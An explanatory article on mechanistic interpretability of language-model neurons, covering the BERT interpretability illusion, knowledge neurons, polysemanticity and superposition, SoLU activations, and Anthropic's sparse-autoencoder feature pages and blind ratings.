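BERT puts a marker token at the start of every input, and researchers often use the final vector at that position as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of that vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron, so each neuron has one activation per sentence rather than one per token.

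These are coordinates of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Neuroscope displays, so there is less reason to expect any of them to represent a single thing. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the effect occurred there too, but they left the study of individual tokens for later work.

The sentences came from four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Sentences |
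|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wiki | A random sample of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | A sample of online novels from BookCorpus | 198,085 |

### What the annotators saw

Two annotators read each set of ten sentences. A set contained a neuron's ten top-activating sentences from one dataset, the ten top-activating sentences for a random direction (which mixes all 768 coordinates), or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. They looked for any property that at least three sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length.

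| Sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Within one dataset, then, the patterns are far more common than expected by chance. They also covered more of the sentences, about 6.8 out of ten for neurons compared with 5.1 for random sets. But a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets (last row), so someone browsing neuron pages alone may see patterns that are due to chance. Geva and colleagues had no such baseline for their 160 neurons.

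Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. A neuron with one consistent theme would score 1. But the average may be based on few neurons. The paper describes the 25 sets as 25 neurons, but its results divide them among the datasets (five, eight, six and six), which suggests that the 25 sets came from a smaller number of neurons.

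Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so replacing single neurons with combinations of neurons doesn't remove the problem. The result also weakens a common argument for studying single neurons, because a readable list of top sentences isn't evidence that a neuron is special if an arbitrary combination of neurons has one too.

### Different regions, similar neighbours

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. When they plotted the sentence vectors in two dimensions, the datasets formed separate clusters, and a linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a vector came from. The sentences that activate a neuron most in one dataset therefore need not have anything in common with those that activate it most in another.

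This explains why the patterns differ between datasets. The researchers attribute the existence of any patterns to how BERT places similar sentences close together, so that the few sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and share a subject.

An invented example with two coordinates shows both effects. The neuron is the first coordinate, and D is the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so a sentence's score on D is −0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second.

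| Dataset | Subject | Vector | Neuron | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Questions | Songs | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Questions | Maths | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Questions | Maths | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Novels | Emptying pockets | (0.6, −0.7) | 0.6 | −0.92 |
| Novels | Emptying pockets | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.5 | −0.78 |
| Novels | Weather | (−0.2, −0.5) | −0.2 | −0.28 |
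| Novels | Weather | (−0.3, −0.6) | −0.3 | −0.30 |

The neuron's top two sentences are about songs in the first dataset and pockets in the second. For D, the top two are about maths and weather, respectively. Each list has a clear theme because sentences on the same subject lie close together, although nobody chose either direction to represent anything.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how close the top sentences in a list were to one another, and how close each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the dataset. The two sets of distances were more similar in lists where annotators had found a pattern than in lists where they had not (p = 0.0004), but the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level in either Wikipedia dataset alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the patterns come mainly from local similarity. The test doesn't support a claim that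 strong, because it doesn't measure how much of a pattern is due to closeness.

A few unusual sentences also appear on many lists. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and one about songs similar to a Noel Gallagher song was in the top ten for 40. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. The song theme on neuron 221's Quora list may therefore reflect which Quora sentences are outliers more than it reflects anything about the neuron. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

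The remaining source is annotator error. The six annotators' averages ranged from less than 0.6 patterns per list to 1.6.

### Some directions do keep a meaning

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for "global concepts", which become steadily more common along a direction from any starting point in the space. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word or punctuation mark appeared in each group. They called the count monotonic if it rose at every step or fell at every step. A random ordering would be monotonic 1.7% of the time.

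Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs were monotonic. Only 1.9% were monotonic in all four datasets. About 1.6% were monotonic in the same direction in all four, compared with about 0.06% expected from the separate rates if the datasets were independent. The tokens that were monotonic along the most neurons were the quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". Most of the other trends, like the themes the annotators saw, held in only some of the datasets.

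A list of top sentences is a poor way to find a global concept, because each sentence has many properties and the most noticeable one may be incidental. For example, all nine sentences printed for neuron 221 include the name of a person, a band or a football club. The neuron may track names, but names are common in all three sources and nine sentences are too few to tell. Counting names across the neuron's whole activation range would be a better test.

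### Sampling from the training data

One response is to use text from the model's own training data on neuron pages, so that the list reflects the inputs the neuron developed on. Nanda thinks this partly solves the issue, but that the BERT result still points to a real problem.

The BERT experiment gives a reason to agree with him. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, so the dates and the emptied pockets on neuron 221's lists both come from the kinds of text BERT was trained on. Only the Quora questions came from outside that training data. Using only training data would therefore remove the song theme, which came from Quora, but the other two themes would still differ from each other.

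Pooling the sources into one list would hide that disagreement. In the invented example, the top two sentences overall are both about songs, so the pockets disappear from the list. For BERT's neurons, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the other 62%, every sentence in one dataset's top ten scored higher than every sentence in the other's, so a combined top ten would come entirely from one dataset. A page with a separate list for each source would keep the top sentences from both.

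Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, explains the illusion differently. He expects a model's features to be directions that mostly don't line up with single neurons, and a neuron's top text to show whichever feature lines up with it best. If a dataset lacks that feature, the top text shows the next best one. On this view, neuron 221 may really respond to songs, dates and pockets to different degrees. Local similarity, however, could produce the same lists without any of the three having its own direction. Editing sentences could help distinguish these explanations. If songs have their own direction, mentioning one should change the activation by a similar amount in a sentence from a novel and in a Quora question.

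Some researchers have treated variety within a list of top examples as a safeguard, because a theme that appears in both code and novels is less likely to be a quirk of either. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses text from the Pile to study neurons that promote a particular next token. The top prompts in each set it examined came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron's highest activations could still all come from one kind of text, and it does not study weaker activations.

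### Knowledge neurons

In the same month, another group reported neurons in BERT that seemed far more specialised. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for MLP neurons that help the model recall a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT sentences with the answer left blank, like "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the right answer:

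$$\text{score} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to $w$. Dai and colleagues give the integral and approximate it in 20 steps. When only one neuron changes, the integral equals the difference on the right. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.24 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.06.

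For each prompt, they kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, then discarded those that did not recur across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. For comparison, they repeated the procedure using each neuron's activation as its score.

| Measure | Chosen by contribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
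| Neurons shared by two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability with the neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| The same with their activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web text that names both parts of the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons chosen by activation are nearly as active on random text as on text about the fact. Almost half of them are also chosen for unrelated facts, and removing them has little effect. A viewer that listed the most active neurons for a prompt would probably show many neurons like these.

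The attribution method therefore partly explains the contrast with the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked coordinates at random and looked at what activated them. Dai and colleagues searched 36,864 MLP neurons for the few with a consistent effect on one answer, so those neurons should be more specialised than average. The two groups also studied different parts of the network, at different positions in the text.

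The choice of text matters at least as much. Dai and colleagues ranked at most ten web texts per fact, and every one contained both names from the fact. For the Dublin neurons, the most activating text calls Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", while the least activating texts mention it as a place to visit. This ranking fits a precise response to the fact, but a neuron that also responded, even more strongly, to emptied pockets would have produced the same list. The low average on random text shows that the neurons are not active everywhere, but an average can hide a strong response to something rare. Dai and colleagues did not search a general dataset for whatever activated these neurons most, so their results don't rule out a second theme.

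Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, also questioned whether "knowledge" is the right word for what the method finds. They applied it to grammar and found one BERT neuron common to "this" and "that" and another common to "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but had a limited effect on which answer ranked highest. That is compatible with the 29% figure, since a right answer whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.43 may still be the most likely. They also found that the method picks up superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. A neuron can pass the test for a fact about Dublin because it helps to predict "Dublin" near "Ireland" and "capital", whether or not it represents the fact.

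## Polysemantic neurons and Anthropic's blind rating of neuron examples

The different themes on the lists for BERT's neuron 221 may partly reflect how sentences cluster in each dataset. But many neurons are polysemantic even within a single dataset. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

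Whether concepts count as unrelated is partly subjective, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) admit in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They would not call a neuron polysemantic for responding to knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery, but they would if it responded to dice and poetry. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds the causal requirement that changing the neuron's activation must affect the model's behaviour for both concepts, which a viewer that only displays activations can't show.

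According to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found evidence of polysemantic neurons. In *NeuronScope* (not to be confused with Neuroscope), Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models propose explanations for each neuron's top-activating text, split those explanations into single conditions, and group similar conditions. They counted about 4.5 to 5.5 distinct meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Some of these meanings may not be real, because the first step deliberately keeps every plausible explanation.

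### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the most common explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, and the model needs to keep track of three subjects: chess, recipes and tax law. Chess activates neuron 1, recipes activate neuron 2, and tax law activates both. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations, later layers can recover the three features like this:

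- Chess: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$
- Recipes: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1)$
- Tax law: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$

| Subject of the text | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Chess | Recipes | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess and recipes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess and tax law | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

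The scheme works as long as the text has at most one of the subjects, but two together interfere. Chess and recipes together look exactly like tax law, and chess with tax law doubles the tax signal.

Whether this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is present at 1% of positions, independently of the others, two or more coincide at only about 0.03% of positions, so the model can represent a third feature with almost no downside. The scheme is useless if each feature is present half the time, because two or more then coincide at half of all positions.

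In a small dataset, neuron 1's page would show some passages about chess and others about tax law, and neuron 2's would show some recipes and some passages about tax law. In a very large dataset, neuron 1's page might contain only passages about both of its subjects, such as the taxation of chess prizes, because those raise its activation to 2. Neither neuron's page would show that the model recognises tax law when both neurons are on.

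Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn schemes of this kind without anyone designing them. They trained networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

When features were often present, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions. For three equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, in which the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, the values before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5 (with $b$ at zero), and the ReLU removes the two errors. If the first two are present, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out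 at half their true strength.

In those networks, nothing ties features to particular coordinates of $h$. When the researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer, many neurons represented exactly one feature. Polysemantic neurons replaced these as the features became rarer, and some networks had both kinds. The networks also tended to overlap features that rarely occur together, since those seldom interfere. If language models do the same, that would help explain why the subjects on a polysemantic neuron's page often look unrelated. But the features in these experiments were random numbers, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the results apply to real networks.

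### Compound words in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of the text from a small number of neurons, sometimes just one. One test was for compound words such as "social security" or "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. To detect "social security", a neuron had to activate on the full phrase but not on "social" followed by a different word or "security" preceded by one.

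For each of the 21 compound words the researchers tried, many single neurons passed the test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, these neurons activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One early-layer neuron in the smallest model activates on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven". In 16 of its top 20 texts from 10 billion tokens of the Pile, it activates on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 texts would reasonably conclude that the neuron detects a German word fragment.

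The model can still get a clear signal by combining such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three in the same layer that activate on "social security". Each also activates on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three separates "social security" from nearly everything else. Suppose all three reach 2 on "social security", for a sum of 6. A phrase that raises one neuron to 4 and leaves the other two at zero has a sum of only 4. A later layer with a threshold of 5 would respond only to "social security".

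Two-token phrases are especially suitable for superposition because only one can end at any given position, so two can't occur together the way chess and recipes can. The weights also fit this account. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, which would cut off weak activations caused by interference.

Single neurons predicted the compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, which is some evidence that the neuron axes matter. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT experiment, random directions produced readable lists as often as neurons did. The two results are compatible because the BERT experiment studied residual stream coordinates and measured readability rather than prediction.

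Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers of the Pythia models that don't look polysemantic, because they seem to respond to a single kind of context. One is active on French text, and another activates on the word "return" only when it appears in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but only 0.2% in the largest.

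The researchers still could not prove that these neurons have only one meaning. A very rare second meaning would be almost invisible in random samples and averages. To find one, someone would have to search sources unlikely to contain French for the text that activates the neuron most.

### An activation function meant to separate features

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one response is to build models that have less of it. Anthropic tried this in 2022 in *Softmax Linear Units*, where Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function GELU with SoLU, which some of the Neuroscope models also use:

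$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of weighted sums for all the neurons in a layer, and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. With GELU, a neuron's activation depends only on its own weighted sum. Softmax divides by a total taken over the whole layer, so a neuron with a large sum lowers the activations of the others. The paper illustrates this with small vectors:

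| Weighted sums | Approximate result of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates an incentive during training to represent important features with their own neurons.

With SoLU alone, the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. To fix this, the researchers added a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, immediately after SoLU. The resulting models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

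### The ratings

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, some of the paper's authors rated random neurons from SoLU models and from ordinary models that were otherwise identical. For each neuron, the rater saw a page much like Neuroscope's, typically with 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each. Red shading showed where and how strongly the neuron activated. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

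The raters did not know which model a neuron came from. They rated 60 neurons from each of ten models, two at each of five sizes ranging from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, for a total of 660.

| Models | Ordinary | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% interpretable | about 60% interpretable |
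| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gap in the first row appeared at four different sizes, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gap at 64 layers is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit had shrunk, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which people are less likely to recognise in two minutes. The 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

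The raters differed in how strictly they applied the rule. One accepted about 20% of ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%, although all three accepted about 60% of SoLU neurons. It seemed from later discussion that the stricter rater had been less willing to ignore small activations.

The raters also saw few texts that fit a pattern but failed to activate the neuron. If a neuron responded to only some phrases about music, a page of its top texts would not show the music phrases that left it inactive. A rating of "interpretable" therefore means that someone quickly found a plausible explanation, which could still be wrong.

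The researchers found SoLU models much easier to explore. In early layers, one neuron responds to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responds to numbers only when they count people. In a one-layer model, a neuron activates on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights promote random-looking strings with mixed capitals and suppress common English words, as expected if the neuron detects base64.

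### What the extra LayerNorm lets through

The extra LayerNorm may undo part of what SoLU does. For example, in a layer of eight neurons, one feature might give a single neuron a weighted sum of 4, and another might give four neurons a weighted sum of 1 each. All other sums are zero. This example ignores the learned scaling that a LayerNorm usually includes.

| Feature | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
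|---|---|---|
| In one neuron | 3.55 on one neuron, 0 on the others | 2.65 on one neuron, −0.38 on the others |
| Spread over four | 0.18 on four neurons, 0 on the others | 1 on four neurons, −1 on the others |

After SoLU, an active neuron in the first row is about 19 times as active as one in the second. The LayerNorm reduces this ratio to less than 3 and gives the two vectors the same overall length. The raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature would have been nearly invisible, but the rest of the model received the rescaled activations.

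Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models were using this route to keep features in superposition. To check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seems to respond to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of the body. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. He did not sort the examples blind, but the difference was large enough that they believed it was real.

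Performance dropped, then recovered once the LayerNorm let spread-out features through, and the researchers took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition. They had originally added the LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it may also have helped in that way.

### Clean in the top 20, mixed below

The researchers later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the ratings. Top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it activates strongly. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning at weaker activations too, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for models designed to make strong activations readable. SoLU suppresses weak activations in favour of strong ones, so it could make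 a neuron's top 20 texts easier to interpret without making the rest much easier.

The invented neuron below has 22,940 texts on which its activation peaks above 2.

| Peak activation | Chess | Recipes | Tax law | Share about chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 6–8 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 75% |
| 4–6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 40% |
| 2–4 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| All | 3,340 | 10,100 | 9,500 | 15% |

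The top 20 texts are all about chess, so a rater would mark the neuron as interpretable. But 85% of the texts are about something else. A weak activation has less effect on the residual stream than a strong one, but even if each text is weighted by its activation, using the middle of its range, chess accounts for only 18% of the total.

A page could show this by including texts from the whole range. With five random texts from each row, about 11 of the 20 would be about chess and nine about recipes or tax law. Bricken and colleagues changed their ratings in this way in 2023, dividing each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals and sampling from all of them. They reported that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when people see only the top examples.

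Image models provide similar evidence. The usual automatic methods for labelling their neurons use only the highest 0.5% of each neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, labelled several activation ranges separately and got different labels for different ranges, so the highest activations gave only a partial view of the concepts a neuron recognises. In preliminary experiments, they also found that the network uses several ranges when making decisions, so the lower ones are not just noise.

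Weak activations in language models may be informative too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the activations that different categories of text produce in the same neuron. Most polysemantic neurons it examined in GPT-2 had a different average activation for each category, with limited overlap, although some overlapped completely. If one subject usually produces activations around 3 and another around 6, the top-activating text will show only the second, however much text there is about the first.

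### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Anthropic's researchers eventually concluded that changing the architecture could not solve the problem. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, a much stricter constraint than SoLU. This eliminates superposition, because no feature can be spread over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain why using a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each has its own correct next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token.

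- **The neuron responds only to A.** When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has a loss of zero. When it is off, three tokens are equally likely and the loss is ln 3, or 1.10. Since it is off three-quarters of the time, the average is 0.82.
- **The neuron responds to A and B.** Whether it is on or off, two tokens are equally likely, so the loss is always ln 2, or 0.69.

Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss. It halves the possibilities every time, while the neuron with one meaning is very informative a quarter of the time and not much help otherwise.

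A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because a layer with no more features than neurons could still represent those features along axes that don't line up with the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cites research in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

Bricken and colleagues' argument depends on the loss used to train language models. A network trained to minimise squared error does not necessarily benefit from combining features in this way. They therefore left the language model unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, with a squared-error loss to reconstruct the language model's activations.

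## Anthropic's 2023 feature browser: pages for dictionary-learned features

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list, called a dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of neurons, so it can involve one neuron or hundreds. Researchers call the general method dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues trained many dictionaries on a small language model and published a browser with a page for each feature.

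### From neurons to features and back

Let $x$ be the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one token. An encoder computes the feature activations $f$, and a decoder uses them to build an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each row of $W_e$ holds the weights that detect one feature. The matching column of $W_d$, which always has length 1, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

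$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes using many features at once. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy the input perfectly by giving each neuron its own feature, and the features would provide no new information.

Take the invented layer in which chess activates neuron 1, recipes activate neuron 2 and tax law activates both. Suppose that $b_d$ is zero and that the autoencoder has learned these three features:

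- Chess: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with direction (1, 0)
- Recipes: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, with direction (0, 1)
- Tax law: $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.41x_1 + 1.41x_2 - 1.41)$, with direction (0.71, 0.71)

| Subject of the text | $x$ | Chess | Recipes | Tax law | $\hat{x}$ | Squared error | Penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
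| Tax law | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Chess and tax law | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2.83 | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.38 |

The chess and recipes features could also rebuild (1, 1) if each had an activation of 1, but the penalty would then be 0.20 instead of 0.14, so training favours a separate feature for tax law.

In the last row, the encoder overestimates tax law because it has only one weighted sum and a ReLU to separate the subjects with. A method that searched for the best combination of features for each text would do better, but Bricken and colleagues worried that it might be too strong and find features that the language model itself cannot read. By comparison, a sparse autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

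The penalty also shrinks the activations slightly. On the tax-law text, the total loss is lowest when the tax feature is at 1.36 rather than 1.41, although the reconstruction is then only (0.96, 0.96). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders.

### A model with 512 neurons

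The 2023 work used a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. Bricken and colleagues recorded the vector of neuron activations at 250 tokens in each of 40 million texts, and trained each dictionary on about 8 billion of these vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

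Because the model has only one layer, its neurons' output goes almost directly to the prediction, so it is easy to calculate which tokens a feature promotes. But results from such a simple model may not carry over to larger ones.

Some features stop activating during training. The researchers periodically reset these to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated less than once per million examples. The researchers excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, from the ratings described below.

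### What a feature page contains

Anthropic's feature page shows top examples, as Neuroscope does, but also examples at evenly spaced activation levels between zero and the feature's maximum, so readers can see a second meaning that appears only at half strength. Each example includes only four tokens on either side of the selected one, far fewer than a Neuroscope text. Readers can scan dozens of examples quickly, but they can't see a cause that lies more than four tokens back.

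The page has a histogram of how often the feature reaches each level of activation, and gives the share of tokens on which it is active. A list of top texts can't show this. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel project, also counts each token within each range of activation for features that respond to only a few tokens. For one feature, most of the activations were on apostrophes, especially the strongest ones.

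The page then lists the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, which top-activating text does not show. The calculation is the same as for a single neuron, except that it combines the output weights of all the neurons in the feature's direction and approximates the normalisation step that follows. For a more direct test, Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero throughout a text. Coloured underlines in the examples mark the tokens that the model then predicted worse or better, with a different colour for each.

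Finally, the page lists the neurons whose activations are most similar to the feature's. A reader can open those neurons' pages to check whether the feature is new or just duplicates a neuron that was already easy to interpret.

A second interface, organized by text rather than by feature, shows every feature active at each token in 25 texts. The *sae-vis announcement post* presents an open-source library for building both kinds of view. Most features on Neuronpedia have what its *SAE Features* documentation calls an "Anthropic-style dashboard".

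Anthropic's researchers still rely on such pages. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) called the pages an essential tool for both features and neurons, and built a similar viewer for attention heads. Attention heads can also be polysemantic. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which earlier work had linked to measuring line width, also connects the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words.

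### The Arabic-script feature and neuron 489

Feature 3450 in the main dictionary responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a program can recognise Arabic characters, so they could check every activation automatically. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The feature is much less specific at low activations. Arabic script accounts for 98% of tokens where the activation is above 5, but only 25% where the feature is barely active.

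Feature 3450 also misses some Arabic. In the random examples, it was inactive on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different feature was active on all of them. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens in this model. Feature 3450 responds to the second, and another feature responds to the first.

The feature promotes Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, the output shifted as expected for an Arabic feature.

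They then looked for a neuron that does the same job:

- **Top examples.** Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic script in its top 20 examples. It had a single Arabic example, along with 18 in English and one in Cyrillic.
- **Weights.** The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in size on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative.
- **Activations.** The neuron most correlated with the feature is number 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic accounts for a thin sliver of its activity, and many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean.

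Someone reading all 512 neuron pages would probably conclude that the model has nothing specific to Arabic. Neuron 489 is also the closest match for a Hebrew feature, though the correlation is only 0.1. Languages rarely appear together, so they are good candidates for superposition.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. Its dictionary contained an Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first model's Arabic feature. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features therefore recur across models more reliably than neurons do, at least when the models have the same design and training data.

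### The blind ratings

Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and the other cases in the paper were easy ones. To find out about typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. For each one, he formed an interpretation from the examples and the promoted tokens, then awarded points:

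| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the highlighted tokens in this range fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly separate in size? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a full score for the promoted tokens makes the next question irrelevant. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn had no idea what the neuron represented.

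That gap is huge, and one rater's generosity or strictness is unlikely to explain it alone. But the blinding was probably imperfect. On random text, features had an activation of zero 88% of the time on average and neurons only 54%, so a rater who knew the project could often have guessed whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. The neurons also did much worse than the ordinary neurons in Anthropic's SoLU study, probably in part because the SoLU raters judged only the strongest activations. The models and scoring rules also differed.

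Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude as the judge. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to pick out promoted tokens from a list that was half random. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Claude also predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons.

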